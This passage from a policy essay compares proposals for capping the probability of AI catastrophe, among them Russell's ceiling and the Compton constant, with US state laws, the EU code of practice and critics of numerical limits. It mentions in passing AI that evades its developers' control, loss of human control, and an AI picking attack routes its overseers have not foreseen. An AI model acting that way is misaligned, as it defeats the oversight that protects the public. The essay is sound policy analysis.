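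He seems willing to accept the consequences of a strict rule. He suggests that if training a giant black box cannot support the guarantees people need, it may not be a feasible way to build these systems. He thinks somebody could build a safe superintelligence by a different, more difficult route. In October 2025 he, unlike Amodei and Altman, signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it could be done safely.

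For current frontier models, a ceiling of 1 in 100 million would also amount to a ban, because no developer can produce the required evidence. Supporters should say so plainly, since a voter who supports a safety standard may not want a moratorium. They could add that the ban would end for any company that built a system that passes. Companies would have plenty of reason to try, since Whitworth cites a prediction that investment in AI will reach £3 trillion by 2028.

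### The Compton constant

Such a law could limit the "Compton constant", the probability that humanity loses control of a superintelligent AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named the quantity and called on AI companies in 2025 to calculate it.

The name refers to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the American atomic bomb project. He and his colleagues considered whether a nuclear explosion could set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, wrote that he would have stopped the project if the probability had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. If her account is right, Compton had set a numerical ceiling on the probability of human extinction without any law or public consultation.

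Tegmark wants companies to state the risk as a percentage instead of saying they feel confident. He argues that if several companies did the calculation and agreed on the result, this would create the political will for international safety rules. His proposal would require companies to estimate the risk but would not limit it, so a company could report 30 percent and carry on.

A legislature could add a limit like Russell's, but it would have to recognize that his limit and the Compton constant measure different things. The Compton constant is the probability that people lose control of an AI, whether or not it kills them. It would leave out a pandemic that a terrorist started with the help of an AI that was entirely under control.

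The two limits also cover different periods. Compton's limit of three in a million applied to a single decision, while Russell's ceiling is yearly and would take 300 years to allow that much risk. A limit per release might suit AI better if the main danger comes when a developer first switches on a much more capable system. Russell's own comparison fits a yearly limit better, because he describes the whole world boarding an aeroplane that never lands and so has to keep working for ever.

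### Who estimates and who checks

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, most of whom work at the French non-profit SaferAI, outline how a regulator might apply a ceiling. In their scheme, the regulator requires developers to model the risks of their systems, and independent experts audit the work. To decide whether to certify a system for deployment, the regulator then compares the results with levels of risk that society has agreed in advance to tolerate.

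The modelling would adapt the methods of probabilistic risk assessment, such as fault trees and event trees, to AI. Touzet and colleagues object that public estimates of AI risk mostly measure only what a model can do. The risk also depends on factors such as who wants to misuse the model and what they would need besides it.

Suppose that 20 groups a year try to use a model for an attack that would kill thousands of people. The developer has trained the model to refuse and installed a separate monitor, and each safeguard stops 99 percent of attempts. If the safeguards fail independently, 1 attempt in 10,000 gets past both, or one every 500 years. If every attempt that gets past the model also gets past the monitor, 1 in 100 succeeds, or one every five years. A regulator that tolerates a 1 in 100 chance of a successful attack per year would approve the system on the first assumption and reject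 it on the second. Touzet and colleagues therefore want developers to model such dependencies explicitly and to update the results as tests and incidents provide new information.

They also compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five fields combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against particular events. For example, the FAA forbids any aircraft design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe. Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI. They admit that firm guarantees are out of reach for systems whose inner workings come from training, so they call for research into AI that developers can prove to be safe.

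The weak point is that the company makes the first estimate. Boeing also made the first assessment of MCAS, and the FAA did not know enough about the system to see that Boeing's assumptions were wrong. Auditors of an AI company would need much better access than the FAA had.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, rely on testing instead. A public authority first sets an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs over which the system must meet it. A statistical test then puts an upper limit on the system's real failure rate. Anyone who repeats the test with the same probability and range will either confirm the system's certificate or invalidate it.

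The tester does not need access to the inside of the system. For software that recognises objects in pictures, the tester makes many slightly altered copies of a picture the software identifies correctly. For each copy, the tester records the software's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or a standard transformation can make them do so, the tester can calculate how often a random alteration would push a wrong answer past a chosen level of confidence. The tester repeats this for a random selection of pictures and averages the results to get a rate for a category, with a margin of error. Levy and Perl cite a check on small neural networks for avoiding mid-air collisions, where the exact values can be calculated. The estimates differed from those values by less than 1 percent.

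Levy and Perl demonstrate the scheme on an automatic braking system, which suits it better than a frontier model would. The test covers errors that arise inside the model under random disturbance. They explicitly leave out malicious attacks, so the test would not cover someone who spends a week persuading a chatbot to help with a bioweapon. They also acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a bell curve, for example when language models face random typing errors.

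The first stage would still be useful for frontier AI. If a public authority commits to a number before anyone runs a test, the developer and the regulator cannot adjust their idea of acceptable risk to fit the result. Touzet and colleagues also separate these two jobs and leave policymakers to set the tolerable level. Both schemes require someone to estimate very small probabilities, which is itself a problem.

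### A number for eight billion deaths

One way to find candidate ceilings is to take limits that governments already use and extend them to an event that kills all 8 billion people. The officials who set these limits did not have extinction in mind, so the results are only illustrations.

The Dutch limit on individual flood risk is the easiest to extend to AI. It caps each person's chance of dying in a flood at 1 in 100,000 per year. Because extinction would kill everyone, the same limit applied to AI would cap the probability of extinction at 1 in 100,000 per year.

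The British criterion for an accident that kills 50 people or more is 1 in 5,000 per year. If the permitted probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the ceiling for extinction is:

1/5,000 × 50/8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10^-12, or 1 in 800 billion per year

The Dutch line for chemical plants falls with the square of the number of deaths, which gives a far smaller figure:

1/1,000 ÷ (8,000,000,000)^2 ≈ 1.6 × 10^-23, or 1 in 64,000 billion billion per year

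| Starting point | Ceiling on extinction per year | Average deaths at that ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch limit on individual flood risk | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 per year |
| Russell's proposal | 1 in 100 million | 80 per year |
| British criterion, in proportion to deaths | 1 in 800 billion | 1 per century |
| Dutch line for chemical plants | 1 in 64,000 billion billion | 1 in 8,000 billion years |

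The loosest ceiling is about 640,000 trillion times the strictest, although every row concerns the same event and death toll. No row uses facts about AI, so better AI research would not narrow the gap. The ceilings differ because the people who set the original limits gave different weight to the risk to each person, the total number of deaths and the extra aversion to a single huge disaster.

Russell's number is 8,000 times looser than the one based on the British criterion, even though it sounds extreme. Anyone who finds it absurdly strict seems to need a reason why the neighbours of a factory deserve more protection than the human race. One reasonable explanation is that the British criterion applies to a single industrial site, and a country has many. If 8,000 sites each had a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of killing 50 people, they would kill 80 people a year on average, the same average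 as Russell's ceiling allows.

A law would therefore have to say whether the ceiling applies to each model or to all AI together. The total risk matters because humanity can only die out once, so a regulator would have to divide a total ceiling into shares, as British officials did for Concorde. If there were 100 frontier models in the world, each model's equal share of Russell's ceiling would be 1 in 10 billion per year.

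None of these limits counts the people who would never be born after an extinction, and including them would justify a stricter ceiling. The limits also leave out the benefits of AI, which could justify a looser one. If AI prevented a million deaths from disease every year, even the 80,000 in the first row would be acceptable in a calculation based purely on average deaths.

For now, the choice between these ceilings may matter less than it appears from the table. Hubinger's estimate of about 1 percent per year is a thousand times the loosest of the four, so a developer who agreed with him could not lawfully release a frontier model under any of them.

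If developers learn to make and measure much safer systems, someone will have to choose the ceiling. Engineers can work out what each choice implies, but they have no special authority over how much risk other people should bear. AI companies are poorly placed to choose because they would collect much of the profit while everyone shared the danger. Russell's figure is a claim about what the human race would accept, and he objects to people who want to hurry AI without asking everyone else. The Dutch parliament could set the limit on flood risk because the people behind the dikes elect it, but a ceiling chosen in Washington or Beijing would also set the risk for billions of people who have no vote in either place.

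## The case for capability thresholds and safety frameworks

Many people who take catastrophic AI risk seriously would rather have the law regulate what someone can check today than cap the probability of a catastrophe. They want rules about whether a model has a dangerous ability, whether its safeguards work, and whether its developer has published the results. Testers can measure how often a model gives correct advice on growing a dangerous virus, but not the yearly probability that somebody will use the advice to start a pandemic. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have largely taken this view, and their laws rely on safety frameworks that the developers write themselves.

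### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three quantities that a rule could limit. The computation used to train a model is easy to measure, even in advance, but is only a rough guide to danger. The model's capabilities are a better guide, and tests can measure them with much less uncertainty than the risk. The risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, is what the public cares about, but estimates of it are still unreliable.

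They therefore want regulators to use computation as a first filter and capability thresholds as the main trigger for extra safeguards. A risk threshold, meaning a limit on how much risk is acceptable, would help determine where to set the capability thresholds.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a government will tolerate an increase of 1 in 10,000 per year in the probability of a large biological attack. Ten groups a year attempt one, and without AI each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so the probability starts at about 1 in 1,000 per year. A model that raises every group's chance by a tenth adds 1 in 10,000, which is the limit. The capability threshold is therefore a one-tenth increase in a group's chance of success, and testers can look for it by comparing how well people perform a similar laboratory task with and without the model. A model that doubles each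 group's chance adds 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. Its developer could still stay within the limit by releasing it with safeguards that stop nine of the ten groups from getting any help.

The weakness of the estimate is that it depends on the number of malicious groups, which can't be learned by testing the model. If there are 100 groups, a model exactly at the capability threshold adds ten times the tolerated risk. Koessler and colleagues note that governments have the intelligence on malicious groups while companies know what their models can do, so neither has all the information needed to make the estimate.

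They still see advantages in starting from a tolerable risk. A company that sets its thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons separately may accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. Choosing a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk is acceptable.

However, a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates, and people disagree widely about how high the threshold should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the tolerated frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the country and industry.

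Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. Crossing one might require a company to notify its board or the regulator, or to run more tests. Risk thresholds should count for more if estimates become more reliable. Russell agrees that nobody has a reliable estimate today, but he would withhold approval until somebody does. Koessler and colleagues would regulate something else in the meantime.

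In 2025, Campos and colleagues turned the idea into a more definite procedure, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* summarises. A developer first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then picks one measurable indicator of danger and one of how well its safeguards work. If the danger indicator reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a matching level, and the developer pauses if they can't. The developer has to justify the pairing of levels with a written model of the risk. In the example above, the two levels are the doubled chance of success and the nine groups out of ten that get no help.

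The laws have adopted only part of this procedure. They use computation as the filter and require developers to set capability thresholds, but they don't require anyone to state a maximum probability first.

### Three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), in force since January 2026, has had more influence on other American states than any other law. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches defining and assessing its own thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, and how it applies safeguards in response.

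The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will play a significant part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
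- evades the control of its developer or user

SB 53 doesn't prohibit a company from releasing a model that poses such a risk. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessment, follow its own framework, report critical safety incidents (normally within 15 days) and avoid materially false statements about the risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

New York nearly had a stricter law. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This open duty was somewhat like the British test of what is reasonably practicable. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026. The amendment, New York State Senate's *An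 Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the original text with one that closely follows California's law and omits the prohibition.

The final act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator, which can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements.

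On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) defines catastrophic risk as California's law does. From 2028 large developers must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the company cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the company "has substantially complied" with the act's requirements on frameworks, disclosure and reporting, and the company publishes the report with sensitive parts removed.

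New York and Illinois will also prohibit large developers from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement includes the company's name, addresses and owners, so it works as a registration and doesn't test whether the model is safe.

### The European code of practice

As Koessler and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, as posing systemic risk. The act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Its definition of systemic risk refers to serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, but gives no number of deaths.

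Most of the detail is in a code of practice from July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the act. Signatories must do the following for each of the main systemic risks:

1. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in words.
2. Define measurable tiers of risk in terms of the model's capabilities. The developer can add estimates of the risk itself, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of the tiers.
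3. Explain how the tiers show whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and justify that explanation.
4. Go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

The last step is stricter than anything in the three state laws. A signatory that finds the risk unacceptable must stop until it has reduced the risk, much as an aircraft maker cannot sell a design that fails its safety assessment. But the FAA defines "extremely improbable" for aircraft makers, while the code lets each AI developer propose its own definition of "acceptable" and defend it to the European Commission's AI Office.

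### Severity without probability

| Law | Severity named | Probability named | Who sets the acceptable level | Required updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | None | The developer | Developer reviews its framework yearly; a state department reviews who and what the law covers yearly |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | None | The developer | Developer reviews its framework yearly; a state office reports yearly from 2028, with any recommended changes to the law |
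| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same as California | None | The developer | Developer reviews its framework yearly; a state agency reports yearly from 2029, with any recommended changes to the law |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Serious effects on health, safety, rights or society, with no figure | None, but developers must estimate it | The developer, subject to review by the AI Office | Developer assesses its framework at least every 12 months; the Commission can change the computing threshold as technology develops |

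The three states' laws fix the severity of a catastrophe but leave its probability open. The European rules set no number for either, but they are the only ones in the table that require developers to estimate both.

The state laws refer to likelihood in words, by requiring a risk to be "foreseeable and material", but they don't specify how likely a risk must be to count as material. One company could decide that a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 51 people is material, and another that it isn't. The British regulator HSE pairs nearly the same death toll with a probability, 1 in 5,000 per year, while SB 53 gives a death toll without a probability.

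HSE uses its severity figure to say which risks are too high, while SB 53 uses its figure to define the risks a company has to write about. A developer that reported a 10 percent yearly chance of killing 51 people would comply with SB 53, provided it had followed its framework and met its other duties.

The yearly review of California's definitions will not necessarily change this. It covers "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to comply, but not "catastrophic risk". California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first recommendations as due by 1 January 2027. The legislature does not have to adopt them.

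### How developers describe acceptable risk

Since the laws leave the acceptable level of risk to developers, much depends on what the frameworks contain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals range from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. Every company scores below 25 percent for defining the risk it will tolerate. The frameworks tend to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them.

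The scores come from SaferAI, which helped design the standard it applies. They measure written commitments, and a company may be more careful in practice than on paper. Still, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low marks.

A few frameworks do contain numbers. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI set a limit on how often its models may answer restricted questions, such as requests for help with weapons. The answer rate in tests must stay below 1 in 20. This is a loose limit on the failure probability per demand. At that rate, someone who rephrased a question 50 times would have about a 92 percent chance of getting an answer if each attempt were independent. The limit also doesn't measure how likely an answer is to lead to an attack.

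Other commitments depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under a policy adopted in February 2026, Anthropic would delay development if it considered itself the leader of the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Neither company states a probability at which the risk becomes too high.

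### Marginal risk

Developers that measure themselves against competitors use a form of marginal risk, which is the increase in risk over a chosen baseline. A good reason to use this measure is that if a terrorist can find a recipe in any library, a model that repeats it adds little danger, and banning the model would achieve little.

Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to measure marginal risk where AI adds to an existing danger, such as cybercrime. They advise measuring the increase as an absolute amount, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks. For a new danger, such as an AI that escapes human control, there is no earlier risk to subtract.

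The result depends on whether the baseline is a world without AI or a world that contains today's models. Suppose a rule lets each new model add 1 in 10,000 per year to the risk from models already on the market. Two companies take turns releasing models, six a year in total, and each model adds the full amount allowed. After five years they have added 30 in 10,000, or about 1 in 330 per year, without breaking the rule. If the baseline were a world without AI, the second release would already have been unlawful. Koessler and colleagues warn that including the models competitors are expected to release would be even worse, since each company could then behave recklessly if it expected the others to.

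SB 53 addresses part of this problem. It excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A company can therefore cite a library book, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that its model's output adds nothing. New York and Illinois use the same words. For dangerous information, the state laws therefore use a baseline without AI models, while several companies' frameworks use competitors' models as the baseline. The exclusion doesn't cover what a model does by itself, such as carrying out a cyberattack.

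### Proposals to block dangerous models

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is forming around published safety frameworks. The paper lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three state laws. Congress is considering similar ideas. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft Great American AI Act, which a Republican and a Democrat released together in 2026. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, defines a frontier model using the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations.

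Some proposals would go beyond disclosure and let the government stop a model. In June 2026 Dario Amodei argued that models should go through rigorous testing, as cars, aeroplanes and drugs do. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as writing that releases failing high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes both a legal power to block deployment and rules to prevent government overreach.

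The company then wrote a draft federal bill, which Politico obtained in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes the procedure. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically test the models and have 72 hours to report any potential catastrophic risk they found. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

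The draft borrows California's thresholds of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), officials would also have to show that the threat was "imminent" and that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The bill would stop states from enforcing tougher safety laws. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called the test an "absurdly high bar" and argued that passing the bill would be worse than doing nothing. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the threshold language came from California law and that the government would keep its other powers, but accepted that it might be time to reconsider the thresholds.

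Cimino is right about where the figures come from, but the draft uses them differently. In California they determine which risks a company must assess and disclose, so a lower figure would give companies more work. The draft uses them to determine when the government can act, so a higher figure protects companies. Amodei's comparison with drugs suggests that a company would have to show its model was safe, as a drug company does, but the draft puts the burden of proof on the government, which would have to show that the model was dangerous.

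A threshold of this kind specifies how bad an event must be before the government can step in, whereas a ceiling on probability limits how likely such an event may be. Suppose a model has a 1 in 20 chance each year of causing a disaster that would kill a million people. That is an average of 50,000 deaths a year, and about a 40 percent chance of a disaster within ten years. But the chance on any given day is only about 1 in 7,000, so officials might never be able to show that the disaster was imminent. A ceiling of 1 in 1,000 per year would make the model unlawful from its first day.

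A blocking order could cost a company billions of dollars, and a government might use a vague power to punish a company it disliked. Requiring the government to show a judge that the danger is "imminent" makes this harder. But courts usually apply such a strict test to dangers they can see coming, and it doesn't suit a release that looks harmless until somebody misuses it.

*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a more flexible design. Regulators could respond to smaller threats by slowing a model down or limiting what it can do, and reserve a full shutdown for the worst cases. A company that ignored an emergency shutdown order could pay up to $20 million per day.

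Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. It would also make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training would let the government act earlier than a rule on releases would, and could prevent harm inside the company. The waiting period would be easy to check, unlike a probability. It would give evaluators time to find problems, but it wouldn't determine how much risk is acceptable once it ends.

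### Weak standards and the defenders' reply

The main objection to safety frameworks is that a company can set itself a weak standard and then comply with it. Suppose one company promises to stop training if its model can design a biological weapon, and another promises only that it "may consider" a pause. Both models gain the ability, and both companies keep training. Under SB 53, the first company could face a penalty for breaking its promise while the second has kept its word, so the law gives companies a reason to promise less.

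*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that some have weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. SB 53 makes such changes easier to spot by requiring a company to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and give its reasons, though it doesn't require the reasons to be good.

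Audits solve only part of the problem. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the Illinois audits will check whether companies comply with "their own standards". An auditor can report that a framework has no capability thresholds, or that the company ignored them, but the act sets no benchmark for judging whether a threshold is too high. California requires no audit. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement there will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

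The defenders reply that lawmakers don't yet know enough to write better standards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma. If governments act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence that later laws can build on. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose what they find, while public bodies check the claims. The report calls SB 53 a first step and says that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and collect information about incidents.

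This is a reasonable defence of a first law. If a legislature had fixed detailed tests in 2023, today's models would probably pass or fail them for irrelevant reasons. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies, which is how SaferAI showed that stronger commitments were feasible.

But even if test results and incident reports improve the estimate of the probability, somebody still has to decide whether a risk of 1 in 1,000 is too high. Koessler and colleagues, who favour capability thresholds for now, think regulators are the most legitimate people to decide. They point out that companies already do so implicitly whenever they release a model, and they argue that work on the question should start early because it is hard.

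Lawmakers could start by requiring each company to state in its framework the highest yearly probability it would accept of killing more than 50 people, without imposing a ceiling themselves. The figure would be rough, but the public could compare it with the 1 in 5,000 that HSE applies to a factory. New York's new office could probably ask for the figure under its power to add reporting requirements, without a new statute.

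## The case against any numerical ceiling for AI

Even asking AI companies to state how much risk they accept assumes that the number would be meaningful. Some critics think it would be a guess. Others fear that companies would choose too high a figure, that a strict limit would cripple the companies it covered, or that any figure above zero would permit a gamble nobody has the right to take.

### No past data

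Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that nobody can justify a probability of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider how a forecaster might persuade a sceptic to accept such an estimate.

A forecaster could estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by counting similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. Insurers' estimates might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers they count. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but neither shows how likely humans are to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The forecaster could also calculate the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids because thousands of small impacts show how much rarer impacts become as asteroids get larger. No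 comparable theory covers technological progress and government policy.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median for people with strong forecasting records was 0.38 percent. This gap remained after the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

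A forecaster's good track record is also weak evidence that their estimates of rare dangers are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Because the error affects only rare events, their scores are almost identical. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

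Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people on the basis of forecasts that reasonable people can reject, though not to forecasting itself. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, and they prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call for resilience and argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse. Their 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that efforts to stop dangerous AI from spreading are brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint.

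### Outcomes that nobody has listed

An analyst also has to identify an event before estimating its probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a new drug that might damage the liver. Doctors know what liver damage looks like, so they only need to find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, nobody has thought of some of the possible disasters, so analysts can't assign probabilities to them.

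Carpenter and colleagues don't conclude that governments should give up on numbers. They propose a method based on an American programme for terrorism insurance, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks. One scenario specifies a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, the quantity of radioactive caesium in it and the direction of the wind. For AI, the method would work as follows:

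1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, such as a terrorist using an AI model to make a nerve agent.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the story is and how much damage it would do.
3. The agency combines these figures with estimates for disasters that have already happened and publishes the result.
4. The agency writes another story, and the process repeats.

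Keeping the two groups separate lets the underwriters be sceptical. If the writers invent a terrifying but far-fetched scenario, the underwriters can give it a probability close to zero.

In a hypothetical example, the ceiling is 1 in 5,000 per year. In the first year, the underwriters consider two separate catastrophes, with probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The total is about 1 in 9,100, so the model passes. In the second year, somebody thinks of a third catastrophe, with a probability of 1 in 5,000. The total rises to about 1 in 3,200, and the model becomes unlawful although it has not changed. Because the total still omits disasters that nobody has imagined, even perfect underwriters could use this method to show only that a model exceeded the ceiling, never that it complied.

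Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They add that an AI that wanted to cause harm might choose a method its overseers had not thought of, so they suggest keeping some of the stories secret.

### Acting without a reliable estimate

One of the first readers to comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the two writers can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably increase that risk.

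The spread of forecasts also matters less for a ceiling than it might seem, because even the more sceptical median is far above the ceiling Russell proposes. That median is 0.38 percent by 2100, which averages about 1 in 20,000 per year, roughly 5,000 times his ceiling of 1 in 100 million. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that even the sceptical forecasts may be far too high, and that nobody could tell.

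Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, see the lack of evidence about AI risks as a reason to regulate. They note that the space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth. They distinguish rules on what developers may do from rules on how they do it, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Rules on how developers work produce the missing evidence with fairly little burden. But Casper and colleagues concede that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to delay rules on what developers may do, which would include a ceiling. Their argument supports requiring developers to estimate the risk more than it supports limiting it.

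Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests reporting ignorance separately. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star while the other two are blank. Lohn would call this a belief of 1/6 in a star, because you have seen a star on one of the six sides. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, since you have evidence against it on only two sides. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three sides seen has a star.

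The same probability can therefore reflect very different states of knowledge. An expert who gives a 25 percent chance of extinction may have strong evidence on both sides. Another may give the same figure with almost no evidence, so that the belief could be 0.1 percent and the plausibility 99.7 percent. A law could apply its ceiling to either measure. With a ceiling of 1 percent, the AI the second expert assessed would pass if the law limited belief, because there is so little evidence of danger, but fail if it limited plausibility, because there is so little evidence of safety. Choosing the measure is another way of deciding whether the government has to prove danger or the developer has to prove safety. Lohn admits that belief and plausibility are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, so they don't remove the need for judgement.

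### Lax numbers and who sets them

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, worry that AI companies are replacing strict safety standards with weaker ones of their own. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they contrast this with the engineer Chauncey Starr's early work on nuclear risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should calculate a risk and leave elected institutions to decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he recommended limiting a person's risk of death to 1 in 10,000 per year, a figure he based on the risks people accept in everyday life.

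According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies now both set safety targets and argue that their own systems meet them, and they have changed the meaning of established terms. In traditional engineering, a safety case is an argument that a system meets a target somebody has already set. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses the safety case to set the target. A company that does this can choose a target its product already meets.

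xAI's later limit on answers to restricted questions suggests how low such a target can be. Engineers grade safety equipment on a four-level scale. At the strictest level, the equipment may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, and at the weakest, at most once in 10. A safeguard that lets through 1 restricted question in 20 would only reach the weakest level.

Khlaaf and West are mainly concerned with military AI. They cite the Israeli military's use of AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages in Gaza, despite evidence that such models handle Arabic poorly. They fear that low standards in war will become normal for police forces, power grids and other civilian systems.

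Khlaaf and West's argument counts against the numbers that companies choose for themselves, but it supports a ceiling that a legislature sets after public debate. They want public bodies to decide how many deaths society will accept. They would still reject a ceiling like Russell's, because they regard extinction by AI as speculative and think engineers can only judge whether a system is safe for a particular use. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a specific aircraft design and have no test for vehicles in general.

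A legislature could partly meet the second point by setting separate ceilings for uses such as selecting military targets. But a general-purpose model can contribute to a pandemic through a use that nobody approved, and separate ceilings would not cover that use. An overall ceiling would cover it only if someone could estimate the combined risk from every use, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to that estimate too.

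### Bans, incumbents and rivals

Other critics expect a strict safety rule to stop useful AI, protect the largest companies or help China. So far they have mostly criticized proposals without a numerical ceiling. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November 2026 plan for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Amodei's plan sets no maximum probability of catastrophe.

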